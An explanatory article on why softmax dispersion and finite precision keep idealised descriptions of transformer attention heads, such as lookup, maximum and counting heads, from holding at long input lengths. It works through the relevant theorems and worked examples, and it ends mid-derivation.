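# How softmax dispersion and finite precision break exact descriptions of attention on long inputs

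## What does it mean to describe an attention head as an exact algorithm?

Attention is the operation that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, uses to carry information from one part of its input to another. A model contains many separate units of attention, called attention heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, often describe a head as an exact algorithm, such as one that picks out the largest item in a list, looks up what followed a word the last time it appeared, or counts brackets. The head itself is not exact, because softmax, the function that sets how much each part of the input contributes, gives every part some share, and because computers store all the numbers involved with a limited number of bits. These two facts may do little harm on short inputs,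 but either can make the description fail on long ones.

### How a head computes its output

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads and usually a small feed-forward network (an MLP) that processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token as having a residual stream, a running sum of vectors that every layer adds its results to and later layers read from. Before a layer reads this sum, layer normalisation typically subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

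A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in view. The result is a score (many papers say "logit"), which is high where key and query match. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}$$

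Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, $a_j$ is its weight, and $T$ is the temperature, which divides all the scores. Lower temperatures concentrate the weight on the highest-scoring tokens. The head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' values. In GPT-style models, a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens.

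In this example, an attention head is meant to look up one value from four tokens. The temperature is 1, and the scores and values are invented.

| Token | Score | e to the score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.0067 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 2 (target) | 6 | 403.43 | 0.9900 | 10 | 9.900 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 4 | 0.010 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.0009 | 3 | 0.003 |

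The target's score is 5 higher than its nearest competitor's, which gives it 99% of the attention. The output is 9.93, where an exact lookup would return 10. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score gap, and raises the target's weight to 0.99995 and the output to 9.9996. No positive temperature makes the output exactly 10. As *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) points out, a softmax weight can be exactly zero only where a mask hides the token. It can be exactly one only where there is a single token to attend to.

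Whether 9.93 is as good as 10 depends on the readout, the later layers that turn the head's output into a decision. If the readout in effect rounds to the nearest whole number, the model gives the same answers as it would with an exact lookup.

### Circuits, and three heads to keep in mind

Attention heads do much of their interesting work in combination. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as having two stages. Researchers first isolate a circuit, a minimal part of the model's computational graph that drives its behaviour on some task, and then assign an algorithm to its parts. Some instead start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network. One much-studied task is to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives the drink to someone. The right answer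 is "Mary", and researchers have traced circuits for this task in GPT-2 and in Pythia, another family of language models.

The simplest example of an attention head described as an algorithm is one that finds a maximum. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with a single attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set of at most 16 items. On sets of these sizes, the head concentrated its weight on the largest item. Their paper, *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, calls a function sharp if its output depends on a constant number of its inputs, however many inputs there are. The maximum is sharp because it depends on one item. An average is not sharp, because each of n items contributes a share of 1/n.

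The induction head is the best-known algorithm of this sort found in language models. If token A appeared earlier with token B after it, and A now appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B (A B … A → B). Elhage and colleagues worked out how it does this in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the residual stream of the next token. The induction head, in the second layer, builds its keys from that information. The query from the current A therefore matches the key of B, the token that followed the earlier A, and the head copies B to the current position. If there is no earlier A, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes nothing.

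The rule works for any A and any B. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) stress that this distinguishes an algorithm from a memorised table of which words follow which. The heads in the 2021 work also followed the rule on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which is unlike ordinary text. But both papers report that heads fit their descriptions imperfectly. The previous-token head in the two-layer model attends primarily to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the current token and the one two back. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences, but note that real heads fall on a continuum and do not show the defining properties perfectly. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as the context grows, by comparing predictions of the 50th and 500th tokens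 in 512-token contexts.

A counting head, by contrast, must attend to many tokens at once. If all tokens in view have the same score, and the value is 1 for tokens of interest and 0 for the rest, the output is the fraction of tokens that are of interest. To get a count instead of a fraction, the head needs a neutral token. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, suggest that the start-of-text token can serve as one. If the head attends equally to the start token and the w tokens it has to count, and the value is 1 for the start token and 0 for the others, the output is x = 1/(1 + w), and an MLP can recover the count as w = 1/x − 1. For example, the output is 1/4 for three tokens and 1/5 for four.

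### Hard attention, RASP and Tracr

Theorists who want to prove what transformers can compute often replace softmax with hard attention, in which only the top-scoring token or tokens receive weight. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024) defines several versions. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among tokens that tie for the highest score, while unique-hard attention gives all of it to one of them, such as the leftmost or rightmost. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that softmax attention approaches average-hard attention as the temperature goes to zero. In the four-token example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised the target's weight from 0.990 to 0.99995.

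*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) treats unique-hard attention as a stepping stone, but argues that it may be more realistic than it appears. Trained transformers often focus on very few positions. They also fail to learn parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, even though theorists have constructed a softmax transformer that computes it. Unique-hard attention cannot compute parity, so on this task it is the better guide to what training produces. This argument concerns which tasks transformers can do, and does not establish the input length up to which a given trained head behaves like its hard counterpart.

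Weiss and colleagues turned the same kind of idealisation into a programming language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The operation *select* takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no condition and, for each query, marks the positions whose keys satisfy the condition. *Aggregate* then averages the values at the marked positions for each query. With keys 0, 1, 2, queries 1, 2, 3 and the condition "key is less than query", *select* marks one position for query 1, two for query 2 and all three for query 3. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, *aggregate* returns 10, 15 and 20.

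A lookup is a select that marks a single position, and a count comes from an aggregate over many positions. The maximum head fits less well, because select evaluates each pair of positions separately and cannot compare candidates. For one of their bracket-matching tasks, Weiss and colleagues had to assume an extra operator, "select-best", to represent softmax's ability to make that comparison. They interpret unmarked pairs as having strongly negative attention scores and marked pairs as having higher scores that are all similar. If a select marks nothing, aggregate returns a default such as zero. Softmax has no equivalent default, because its weights must always sum to one.

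*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) compiles RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer, so that researchers can try interpretability tools on a model whose algorithm they already know. The compiler gives selected tokens a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The start token gets 1 if the head should always attend to it, or ½ if the head should attend to it only when no other token is selected. The compiler then multiplies every score by 100, so an unselected token receives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ (e⁻¹⁰⁰) times the weight of a selected one. At that size, the weights of unselected tokens add up to a negligible total on any practical input. Tracr models therefore come about as close to exact selection as softmax allows, but they do so because the compiler sets the score gaps, whereas a trained head's gaps result from training.

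Tracr also requires a maximum input length to compile a RASP program, although the program itself has no such limit. Tracr needs the maximum because it has to list every value that a variable in the program might take.

### What the idealised algorithm takes for granted

An idealised algorithm, in the sense needed here, is a description of a head or circuit that makes these assumptions:

1. Every token other than the target has a weight of exactly zero. In the four-token example the other three had 1% between them.
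2. Averages are exact. A counting head gives precisely 1/(1 + w) to each token it selects, which requires their scores to be equal, whereas in a trained head they may be merely close.
3. Numbers have unlimited precision. On paper 1/(1 + w) is a different number for every w. For counts of 10,000 and 10,001 the two outputs differ by about one hundred-millionth, and computers round.
4. The same rule holds at every length.

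These descriptions also tend to omit layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues ignored it in their analysis, and Tracr produces models without it. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate trained transformers into a RASP dialect that keeps the softmax, but they assume that a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation with negligible effect.

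The fourth assumption turns a description of observations into a prediction. Huang and colleagues use it to distinguish circuits from programs. They write that a circuit usually applies to particular input lengths and templates, while a program gives one algorithm for all lengths. Researchers often test a circuit but describe it as a program when they publish. For example, "The head attends to the token after the earlier copy" sounds like a claim about any text, even if the head was tested on texts of 512 tokens.

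### Wrong, or right up to some length

A description can be wrong because the model learned a different algorithm. Weiss and colleagues' RASP program for sorting needs two layers, one to work out each token's place in the order and one to move it there. Yet the one-layer transformers they trained to sort averaged 99.0% accuracy, against 99.8% for two-layer models. The one-layer models' attention was relatively uniform. They apparently exploited the small alphabet by counting how often each token occurs, which is enough to produce the sorted list. Describing such a model as running the two-layer program would be wrong at every input length, even if its attention were perfectly sharp.

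For the maximum head, by contrast, "it puts its weight on the largest item" is a fair account of what the head did with up to 16 items. If that description is mistaken, the mistake is omitting the 16-item limit, and tests on short inputs cannot settle whether the limit belongs there. Sun and Toneva cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, which found that one circuit can match several algorithms and one algorithm can match several circuits. For example, no test on 16 or fewer items can distinguish "find the largest item" from "find the largest item among 16 or fewer", because both rules give the same answer.

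A description of a head can be accurate at four tokens and fail at 404, even though the head hasn't changed. If we add 400 tokens to the four-token lookup, each with a score of 0 and a value of 4, the target still has the highest score by a gap of 5, and hard attention would still return 10. But the target's weight falls from 0.99 to 0.50 and the output becomes 6.99, which a readout that rounds will turn into 7.

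*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares trained models with versions simplified by standard tools, such as dimensionality reduction and clustering. The simplified versions consistently matched the originals better on inputs like the training data than on tests of systematic generalisation. Sometimes the original model generalised and its simplified version did not, and sometimes the simplified version did better. An idealised algorithm for a head is likely to err in the second way, because it keeps working at lengths where the head has stopped working. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that the field should judge its progress partly by whether an interpretation predicts what a model does on unseen inputs. In one of its settings, a task with a single type of bracket, some training runs produced models that had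 learned a shortcut but applied it only to inputs unlike those in training, so tests on familiar inputs would have missed it.

A description of an attention head holds at a given length if the readout reaches the same decision from the head's real output as it would from the ideal one. By that standard, the description of the lookup head holds with four tokens and fails with 404. It stops holding at some length in between, which depends on the score gap, the competitors, the precision of the arithmetic and the tolerance of the readout. How far beyond the tested lengths does such a description hold?

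## Why do softmax weights spread out as the input grows?

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so each new token reduces the weight on the tokens already there. A lookup can still work if the new tokens' weights are so small that their total stays small. But if all the scores stay within a fixed range, that total cannot stay small, and each token's weight must fall towards zero as the input grows. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion, and they prove that it must eventually happen in every head that attends to the whole input in a standard transformer.

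### The bounds on a single weight

Suppose that a head's scores lie between m and M however many tokens there are, and let δ = M − m be the width of that range. The score spread of any one attention row, its highest score minus its lowest, can then be at most δ. Lemma 2.1 in the paper concerns a head with n tokens in view and a fixed temperature T above zero. It states that the weight of every token k satisfies

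$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/T} \le a_k \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/T}$$

The proof needs only the definition of softmax, in which the weight of token k is $e^{s_k/T}$ divided by the sum of n such terms. For the upper bound, the numerator is at most $e^{M/T}$. Each term in the denominator is at least $e^{m/T}$, so the whole denominator is at least $n e^{m/T}$. Dividing gives

$$a_k \le \frac{e^{M/T}}{n e^{m/T}} = \frac{1}{n}e^{(M-m)/T} = \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/T}$$

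For the lower bound, the numerator is at least $e^{m/T}$ and the denominator is at most $n e^{M/T}$, so

$$a_k \ge \frac{e^{m/T}}{n e^{M/T}} = \frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/T}$$

Neither δ nor T depends on n, so doubling the number of tokens halves both bounds.

The four-token lookup described earlier has scores from −1 to 6, a spread of 7, at a temperature of 1. The upper bound is then e⁷/n, or about 1,097/n. With 404 tokens, the bound is 2.7, which is useless because no weight can exceed 1, although the target has already lost half its weight. If further tokens with a score of 0 bring the total to a million, the bound is 0.0011 and the target's actual weight is 0.0004. The target still has about 403 times the weight of each added token, the same ratio as with 404 tokens. As long as the scores stay the same, adding tokens lowers the target's weight only because more tokens share the total, and it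 changes neither the order of the existing weights nor the ratio between any two of them.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) had already shown that if scores lie between −A and A, no weight exceeds e²ᴬ/(n − 1). Hahn used this inequality to prove that changing one input symbol changes a transformer's final activation by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. Veličković and colleagues describe their own later work as the first rigorous proof of dispersion. That seems too strong, since Hahn's bound already covers every layer, although he treated it as a step in another argument and dispersion is the main subject of their paper.

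### Why scores stay within a fixed range

The lemma assumes a fixed range of scores. Theorem 2.2 shows that a transformer's own construction imposes one, as follows:

1. A finite vocabulary supplies a finite set of input vectors, which all fit inside a closed region of limited size (a compact set).
2. A feedforward layer applies the same continuous function to every token, and a continuous function maps a compact set to another compact set. The new region does not depend on the number of tokens.
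3. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors. An average cannot leave the smallest convex region that contains the values, however many values there are.
4. Repeating this through all the layers leaves the queries and keys in regions that depend on the model's parameters but not on n. Their dot products therefore have a fixed minimum m and a fixed maximum M.

By the lemma, for any positive threshold ε, every weight is below ε once n exceeds $e^{\delta/T}/\varepsilon$. The argument still holds with residual connections, because the sum of two bounded vectors is also bounded. The result applies to BERT-style models, where every token attends to the whole input. It also applies to GPT-style models, where tokens cannot attend to later ones, because the last token still attends to the whole input.

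This is a problem for any head that computes a sharp function such as the maximum. Veličković and colleagues count an item as contributing to the output only if its weight exceeds some small threshold, and the theorem implies that the largest item's weight will eventually fall below any fixed threshold as the input grows.

The δ in the theorem has to cover every possible input of every length, so it may be much larger than the spread of the logits on any particular text. The weights can therefore disperse at much shorter lengths than the theorem guarantees.

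### Ways around the assumptions

The proof needs a finite vocabulary only to limit the size of the inputs, so real numbers between 0 and 1 would also work. Position codes matter more, because longer inputs bring new positions. The argument holds for codes made of sines and cosines, which stay between −1 and 1. It would fail for a code that included the raw position number, and Hahn's constant A accordingly depends on the size of the position vectors. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which are common in language models, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Rotation does not change a vector's length, and a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the argument also holds for RoPE. It also holds for T5, an older Google model that adds to each score a learned number from a fixed set, chosen by the distance between the tokens. *Attention Alignment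 and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023) found that T5's attention was flatter on longer inputs.

ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases) avoids this spreading. It subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score, so scores have no lower limit. If the penalty is 0.5 per token and the scores are otherwise equal, the nearest token keeps at least 39% of the weight at any input length. But a token 100 places back gets almost no weight, so ALiBi doesn't help a head that has to attend to distant tokens.

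A position code can also help a head choose the right token without keeping that token's weight high. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) separates these two effects in a one-layer, single-head model of a synthetic retrieval task. With relative codes, the selection rule still works on longer inputs, but the right token's weight falls as the input grows. Absolute codes fail at the first position that training did not cover.

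Implementations of layer normalisation add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Without that constant, the function is discontinuous and can enlarge an arbitrarily small difference to full size. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used this property in a transformer they built by hand to decide whether a string of bits starts with a 1. Without layer normalisation, the transformer's confidence fell towards that of a coin toss as the strings grew longer. Layer normalisation without the constant made its confidence independent of length, but with the constant, confidence still declined. Removing the constant preserves confidence in the output but does not stop the weights from dispersing, because the normalised vectors have a fixed magnitude and the scores therefore stay in a fixed range.

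A temperature of zero means hard attention, which does not disperse, but Veličković and colleagues note that large transformers tend not to train well with it. Setting the temperature to zero after training is risky too, because on long inputs the wrong item may have the highest score. Another option is to let the temperature fall as the input grows, since the theorem covers only a fixed one. Chiang and Cholak multiply all scores by log n. If the target leads every competitor by a gap g, its weight becomes

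$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)n^{-g}}$$

which tends to 1 if g is greater than 1 and to 0 if it is smaller. With 1,000 tokens, a gap of 2 gives 0.999 and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.03. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025), which calls dispersion "attention fading", and *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) also scale scores with the logarithm of length. Veličković and colleagues instead propose an adaptive temperature that depends on how spread out the weights already are, and say that it does not escape their theorem.

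The n in the lemma counts only the tokens that a head can see. A head with a sliding window of 1,000 tokens spreads its weights over at most 1,000 tokens, even in a text of a million. The drawback, as *Superlinear Multi-Step Attention* (2026) points out, is that most positions become unreachable once they leave the window. Its design keeps every position reachable by choosing a few spans of text for each query based on their content. Even a local head's weights can spread out too much if its window contains more items than it did in training.

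Another option is to replace softmax with α-entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens that score far enough below the top. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that if k tokens share a high score and all others share a lower one, a fixed gap between the two scores is enough for each of the k tokens to keep a weight of about 1/k at any length. With softmax, the gap would have to grow with the logarithm of the input length.

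Sources disagree about whether linear attention, which drops the exponential, disperses. Veličković and colleagues list it among unnormalised forms that avoid dispersion but make it harder to rank items. *SEMA* (2025) cites evidence from image tasks that it disperses faster than softmax. They may be describing different versions, since many forms of linear attention do normalise by dividing by a sum. Differential attention subtracts one set of softmax weights from another. *SEMA* concludes that it disperses, and Veličković and colleagues think it may.

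### Why training does not simply widen the spread

A large enough δ would postpone dispersion beyond any practical length. The compiled Tracr models described earlier work this way, with a factor of 100 on every score. Proposition 3.1 shows what a trained head would need in order to do the same. Let **y** be the vector from which the head computes its query and **x**ᵢ the vectors from which it computes its keys. Then

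$$\delta \le 2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert \mathbf{y}\rVert\,\max_i \lVert \mathbf{x}_i\rVert$$

Here δ is the spread of one row, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest singular values of the query and key matrices, the most that each matrix can stretch a vector. The query's length is at most $\sigma_Q\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert$, and each key's length is at most $\sigma_K\max_i\lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert$. The size of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the highest and lowest scores differ by at most twice the product of these two bounds. Layer normalisation just before the head limits the lengths of **y** and **x**ᵢ, so the main way to get a wider spread is to increase $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) had already proved a similar result. For vectors of length at most 1, attention cannot stay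 concentrated on one token once the input length reaches the order of $e^{2\sigma}$, where σ is the largest singular value of the combined query-key matrix.

Veličković and colleagues give two possible reasons why trained models keep the spread between scores small. Noise in the training labels discourages very large parameters, and the gradient that lowers competing tokens' scores shrinks once attention is sharp. The second reason follows from the derivative of softmax. At a temperature of 1, a token's weight a changes with its own score at the rate a(1 − a). In the four-token lookup, the token with the lowest score has a weight of 0.0009, so lowering its score further barely changes the weights and produces almost no gradient. Many training recipes also penalise large parameters directly.

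All this suggests that training widens the score gap about as far as the training lengths require. Chiang and Cholak saw something like this when they trained transformers to report a string's first bit. They trained each model on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits and tested it on strings of 1,000 bits. The shorter the training strings, the less weight the first bit received in the test, and models trained on 10-bit strings did hardly better than guessing. They explain this with a simplified model in which the first bit's score must exceed log(n − 1) to guarantee the right answer, so a score just high enough for the training strings is too low for longer ones.

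### A head that finds the maximum

Veličković and colleagues tested their theory on the maximum head introduced earlier. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. Small MLPs processed the items before the single attention head and its output afterwards. Training ran for 100,000 steps on sets of 5 to 16 items, with a penalty on large parameters. Over the course of training the spread grew, and so did the upper bound from Proposition 3.1. The researchers then tested the network on larger sets, drawing the priorities in the same way. These are the average accuracies over ten training runs:

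| Number of items | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% |
| 256 | 81.3% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% |

At 16,384 items, the network did barely better than guessing, which would score 10%. Its attention weights also drifted towards a uniform distribution as the sets grew. The network was still right 94.3% of the time at four times the largest training size, with no sudden drop in accuracy just past 16 items.

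Dispersion at a fixed score gap explains only part of this result. As more priorities fall between 0 and 1, the top two get closer together. Their average difference is 1/(n + 1) for n items, which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.001 for 1,024. The network is continuous, so two items of the same class with nearly equal priorities also get nearly equal scores. As the set grows, more items therefore score close to the one with the highest priority, and the gap between it and the nearest ones shrinks. In some sets it does not have the highest score, and then even hard attention would pick the wrong item. This makes the experiment a harder test than a lookup in which the target's score gap stays the same at every length.

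*Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) had earlier reported similar patterns in transformers trained to sort lists of up to eight whole numbers. On longer lists the attention became "fuzzy", and the models often output the same number repeatedly. The standard transformer sorted fewer than 10% of lists of 100 numbers correctly and had particular trouble telling apart numbers close together, such as 53 and 54.

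Veličković and colleagues also credit Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, but that case is less clear. Models had to output the running parity of a string of bits, which requires finding the right bit at each step. A model trained on 10 to 20 bits was run on a string of 40. A map of which inputs influenced each output showed the expected diagonal up to about the 20th bit, then became scrambled. But when the researchers put a matching random word before each bit and before the corresponding output, the map stayed almost perfect, and models generalised to 60 bits. These markers roughly double the length of the input, which should make dispersion worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that the models failed because they couldn't find a token by its position, and that explanation fits the result better than dispersion does.

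### Measurements on Gemma

Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B, a language model, for the maximum of a sequence and measured the entropy of the attention weights in its first layer. Entropy is lowest when one token has all the weight and highest when all tokens have equal weight, and it rose as the sequence got longer. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence that a head has lost its target. If a head kept half its weight on the target and spread the rest evenly over the other tokens, its entropy would still rise with every added token, growing roughly as ½ log n for n tokens.

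The measured score spreads are more informative. Using a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the researchers recorded the spreads of all the heads in two models:

| Model | Lowest spread | Highest spread | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2.28 | 14.78 | 5.69 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.09 | 32.74 | 5.82 |

These values are far smaller than the number format can hold. A head with a spread of 5.69 and a temperature of 1 can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. The highest spreads, however, allow very sharp attention at that length, and an average over all heads includes many that may have no single target.

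Both models are from 2024, old and small by current standards, and the measurements come from a single file. Current models may have quite different spreads, so these figures show what can happen in a trained model but can't replace measurements of newer ones. More recent evidence also suggests that dispersion matters in practice. For example, *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) argues that dispersion causes a trained retrieval model's failures as the number of documents grows.

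### What the theorem does not say

The theorem guarantees that a head eventually disperses, but it does not give the length at which the head fails. Hahn pointed out that his own asymptotic results also need not reveal practical limits, because for any maximum length someone can construct a transformer that performs perfectly up to that length. In one encouraging example, Yan and colleagues changed their sorting model to mask numbers it had already output, and it then learned larger scores and sharper attention. Trained on lists of up to eight numbers, it sorted lists of 100 without error, even though none of the 100 numbers were masked at the first step.

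Dispersion does not have to produce a wrong answer either. In Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer, every bit except the first has a value of zero in the head that determines the answer. The output shrinks as the string grows but keeps the correct sign, and the model classified strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly. Trained heads are unlikely to have values of exactly zero, so the other positions usually contribute something to the output.

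In a BERT-style model without residual connections, full dispersion in one layer would make all its output vectors identical, and every later layer would disperse immediately. With residual connections or a causal mask, the vectors can remain different, and later layers can increase their differences again. Veličković and colleagues therefore cannot say when dispersion in one layer will cause dispersion in the next.

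Even for a single head, how concentrated attention is depends on how the scores are distributed below the top one, not just on their spread and the input length. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) define N(t) as the number of tokens whose scores lie within t of the top score. They prove that the largest value of log N(t)/t sets the scale of the inverse temperature, β, at which attention changes from diffuse to concentrated. When β is far below this value, the top tokens have almost equal weights, and when it is far above, nearly all the weight goes to one token.

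Suppose two attention rows each have 1,001 tokens, a spread of 10 and a temperature of 1, so β is also 1. In the first row, all 1,000 competitors score 10 below the target. The critical value is 0.69, and the target has 96% of the weight. In the second row, one competitor scores 10 below the target and the other 999 score 1 below it. The critical value is 6.9, and the target has 0.3% of the weight.

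## At what length does a selecting head lose its target?

The length depends on how far the competitors score below the target. It is easiest to calculate when all the competitors have the same score. Real attention rows differ from this case, mostly in ways that shorten the length.

### All competitors at one distance

Suppose a head has n tokens in view at a temperature of 1. The target has a score of s, and each of the other n − 1 tokens has a score of s − g, so g is the score gap. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^s$ gives the target's weight:

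$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + (n-1)e^{s-g}} = \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-g}}$$

Each competitor has $e^{-g}$ times the target's weight. With a gap of 10, it takes about 22,000 competitors to match the target.

| Score gap | Weight at 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 | At 100,000 | At 1,000,000 | Length for half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0.00015 | 149 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 22,000 |
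| 15 | 0.9997 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 3.3 million |
| 20 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.998 | 485 million |

The target's weight declines gradually, so a head of this kind has no single length at which it stops working. Whatever the gap, the number of competitors has to grow 81-fold to reduce the target's share of the weight from 90% to 10%.

Solving the formula for the gap gives

$$g = \log(n-1) + \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

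where log is the natural logarithm. The second term is 0 for half the weight and 4.6 for 99% of it. At a million tokens, the target therefore needs a gap of about 13.8 to keep half the weight and about 18.4 to keep 99%. Every tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the gap required.

The readout may fail well before the target's weight falls to half, the convenient marker used here. In the lookup from the first section, the target still has half the weight at 404 tokens, but a readout that rounds to the nearest whole number already gives 9 instead of 10 at 36 tokens.

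### What the measured spreads allow

The formula converts the score spreads that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma into input lengths. For a given spread δ, the target gets the most weight when it has the highest score and every other token has the lowest. The gap then equals δ, and the target keeps at least half the weight up to about $1 + e^{\delta}$ tokens.

| Head | Score spread | Best-case length for half weight |
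|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, lowest | 2.28 | 11 |
| Gemma 2B, mean | 5.69 | about 300 |
| Gemma 2B, one standard deviation above the mean | 7.74 | about 2,300 |
| Gemma 2B, highest | 14.78 | about 2.6 million |
| Gemma 7B, mean | 5.82 | about 340 |
| Gemma 7B, highest | 32.74 | about 170 trillion |

These lengths are upper limits for the spreads in the table, because a wide spread does not guarantee a wide gap between the target and its competitors. A single token with a very low score can widen the spread without separating the target from the other tokens, and the highest score in the row may not belong to the target. A longer text could contain more extreme scores than the measured code file, which would raise the limit somewhat, but only within the fixed range that the dispersion theorem relies on.

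### Is dispersion only a problem in theory?

The theorem concerns what happens as the input grows without end, so one could argue that it is harmless at the lengths people use. The gap needed for the target to get half the weight grows only logarithmically with length. It rises by 6.9 from 1,000 tokens to a million, and a gap of 20 leaves the target with 99.8% of the weight at a million tokens. If a head's target really scores that far above every other token, describing the head as a lookup is safe for practical purposes.

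But competitors in real text are rarely all at the bottom. If competitor j sits $g_j$ below the target, the target's weight is

$$a = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-g_j}}$$

and the closest competitors can easily dominate the sum. One competitor that scores 1 below the target takes as much weight as 8,100 competitors that score 10 below it.

Near-duplicates of the target are the obvious source of such competitors. For instance, when a head has to select the definition of a variable in a program, there may be several variables with similar names. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves that m competitors with scores within Δ of the target's limit its weight to at most $1/(1+me^{-\Delta})$, however low the other tokens score. Ten competitors within 1 of the target leave it with at most 21% of the weight. Longer texts also tend to contain more near-duplicates. Suppose that one token in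 every thousand scores 1 below the target and the rest score 10 below. The target's weight then falls to half at about 2,400 tokens, compared with 22,000 from the formula for a single gap of 10.

An exact tie is worse, because no temperature can break it. Hayase and Karakida note that if k tokens share the top score, none can have more than 1/k of the weight. They found exact ties at the top in roughly 3% to 9% of the attention rows they measured in two models. A tie doesn't always change the output, though. An induction head that finds five earlier copies of A, each followed by B, can split its attention five ways and still copy B. The tie is a problem if different tokens followed the copies.

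Some competitors also score close to the target by chance. Suppose the competitors' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the target scores 10 above their mean. Because softmax exponentiates scores, the few competitors well above the mean account for most of the competitors' total weight. The competitors together take about as much weight as if each scored 8 below the target, which is their mean raised by half the variance (here 2). The target's weight therefore falls to one half at about 3,000 tokens.

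If the input keeps growing, some competitor will eventually outscore the target. In this example, that becomes likely only at around 3.5 million tokens, more than a thousand times the length at which the target lost half its weight. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) separates these two failures and bases its theorem on the second, in which a target with a limited score advantage faces more and more candidates. The distinction matters because lowering the temperature helps only while the target still has the highest score.

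So the objection holds for isolated targets but is weak elsewhere. A head's gap to a typical competitor is a poor guide to the length it can handle. Estimating that length requires knowing how many competitors score near the top and how that number changes as the text grows.

### Counting the competitors near the top

Hayase and Karakida provide a way to do this. The previous section introduced their function $N_n(t)$, the number of tokens within t of the top score (counting the top token itself), and the critical scale that follows from it:

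$$\Lambda_n = \sup_{t>0} \frac{\log N_n(t)}{t}$$

Equivalently, $\Lambda_n$ is the smallest number for which $N_n(t) \le e^{\Lambda_n t}$ at every distance t. The number of tokens grows at most as fast as $e^{\Lambda_n t}$ with distance t below the top score, while softmax with inverse temperature β shrinks each token's contribution as $e^{-\beta t}$. Whether attention is concentrated depends on whether the growth or the decay is faster.

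The proof makes this precise. Let $t_j$ be the distance of token j below the top score. The top token's weight is 1/Z, where Z adds up every token's weight relative to the top token's:

$$Z = \sum_j e^{-\beta t_j} = \beta\int_0^\infty e^{-\beta t} N_n(t)\,dt$$

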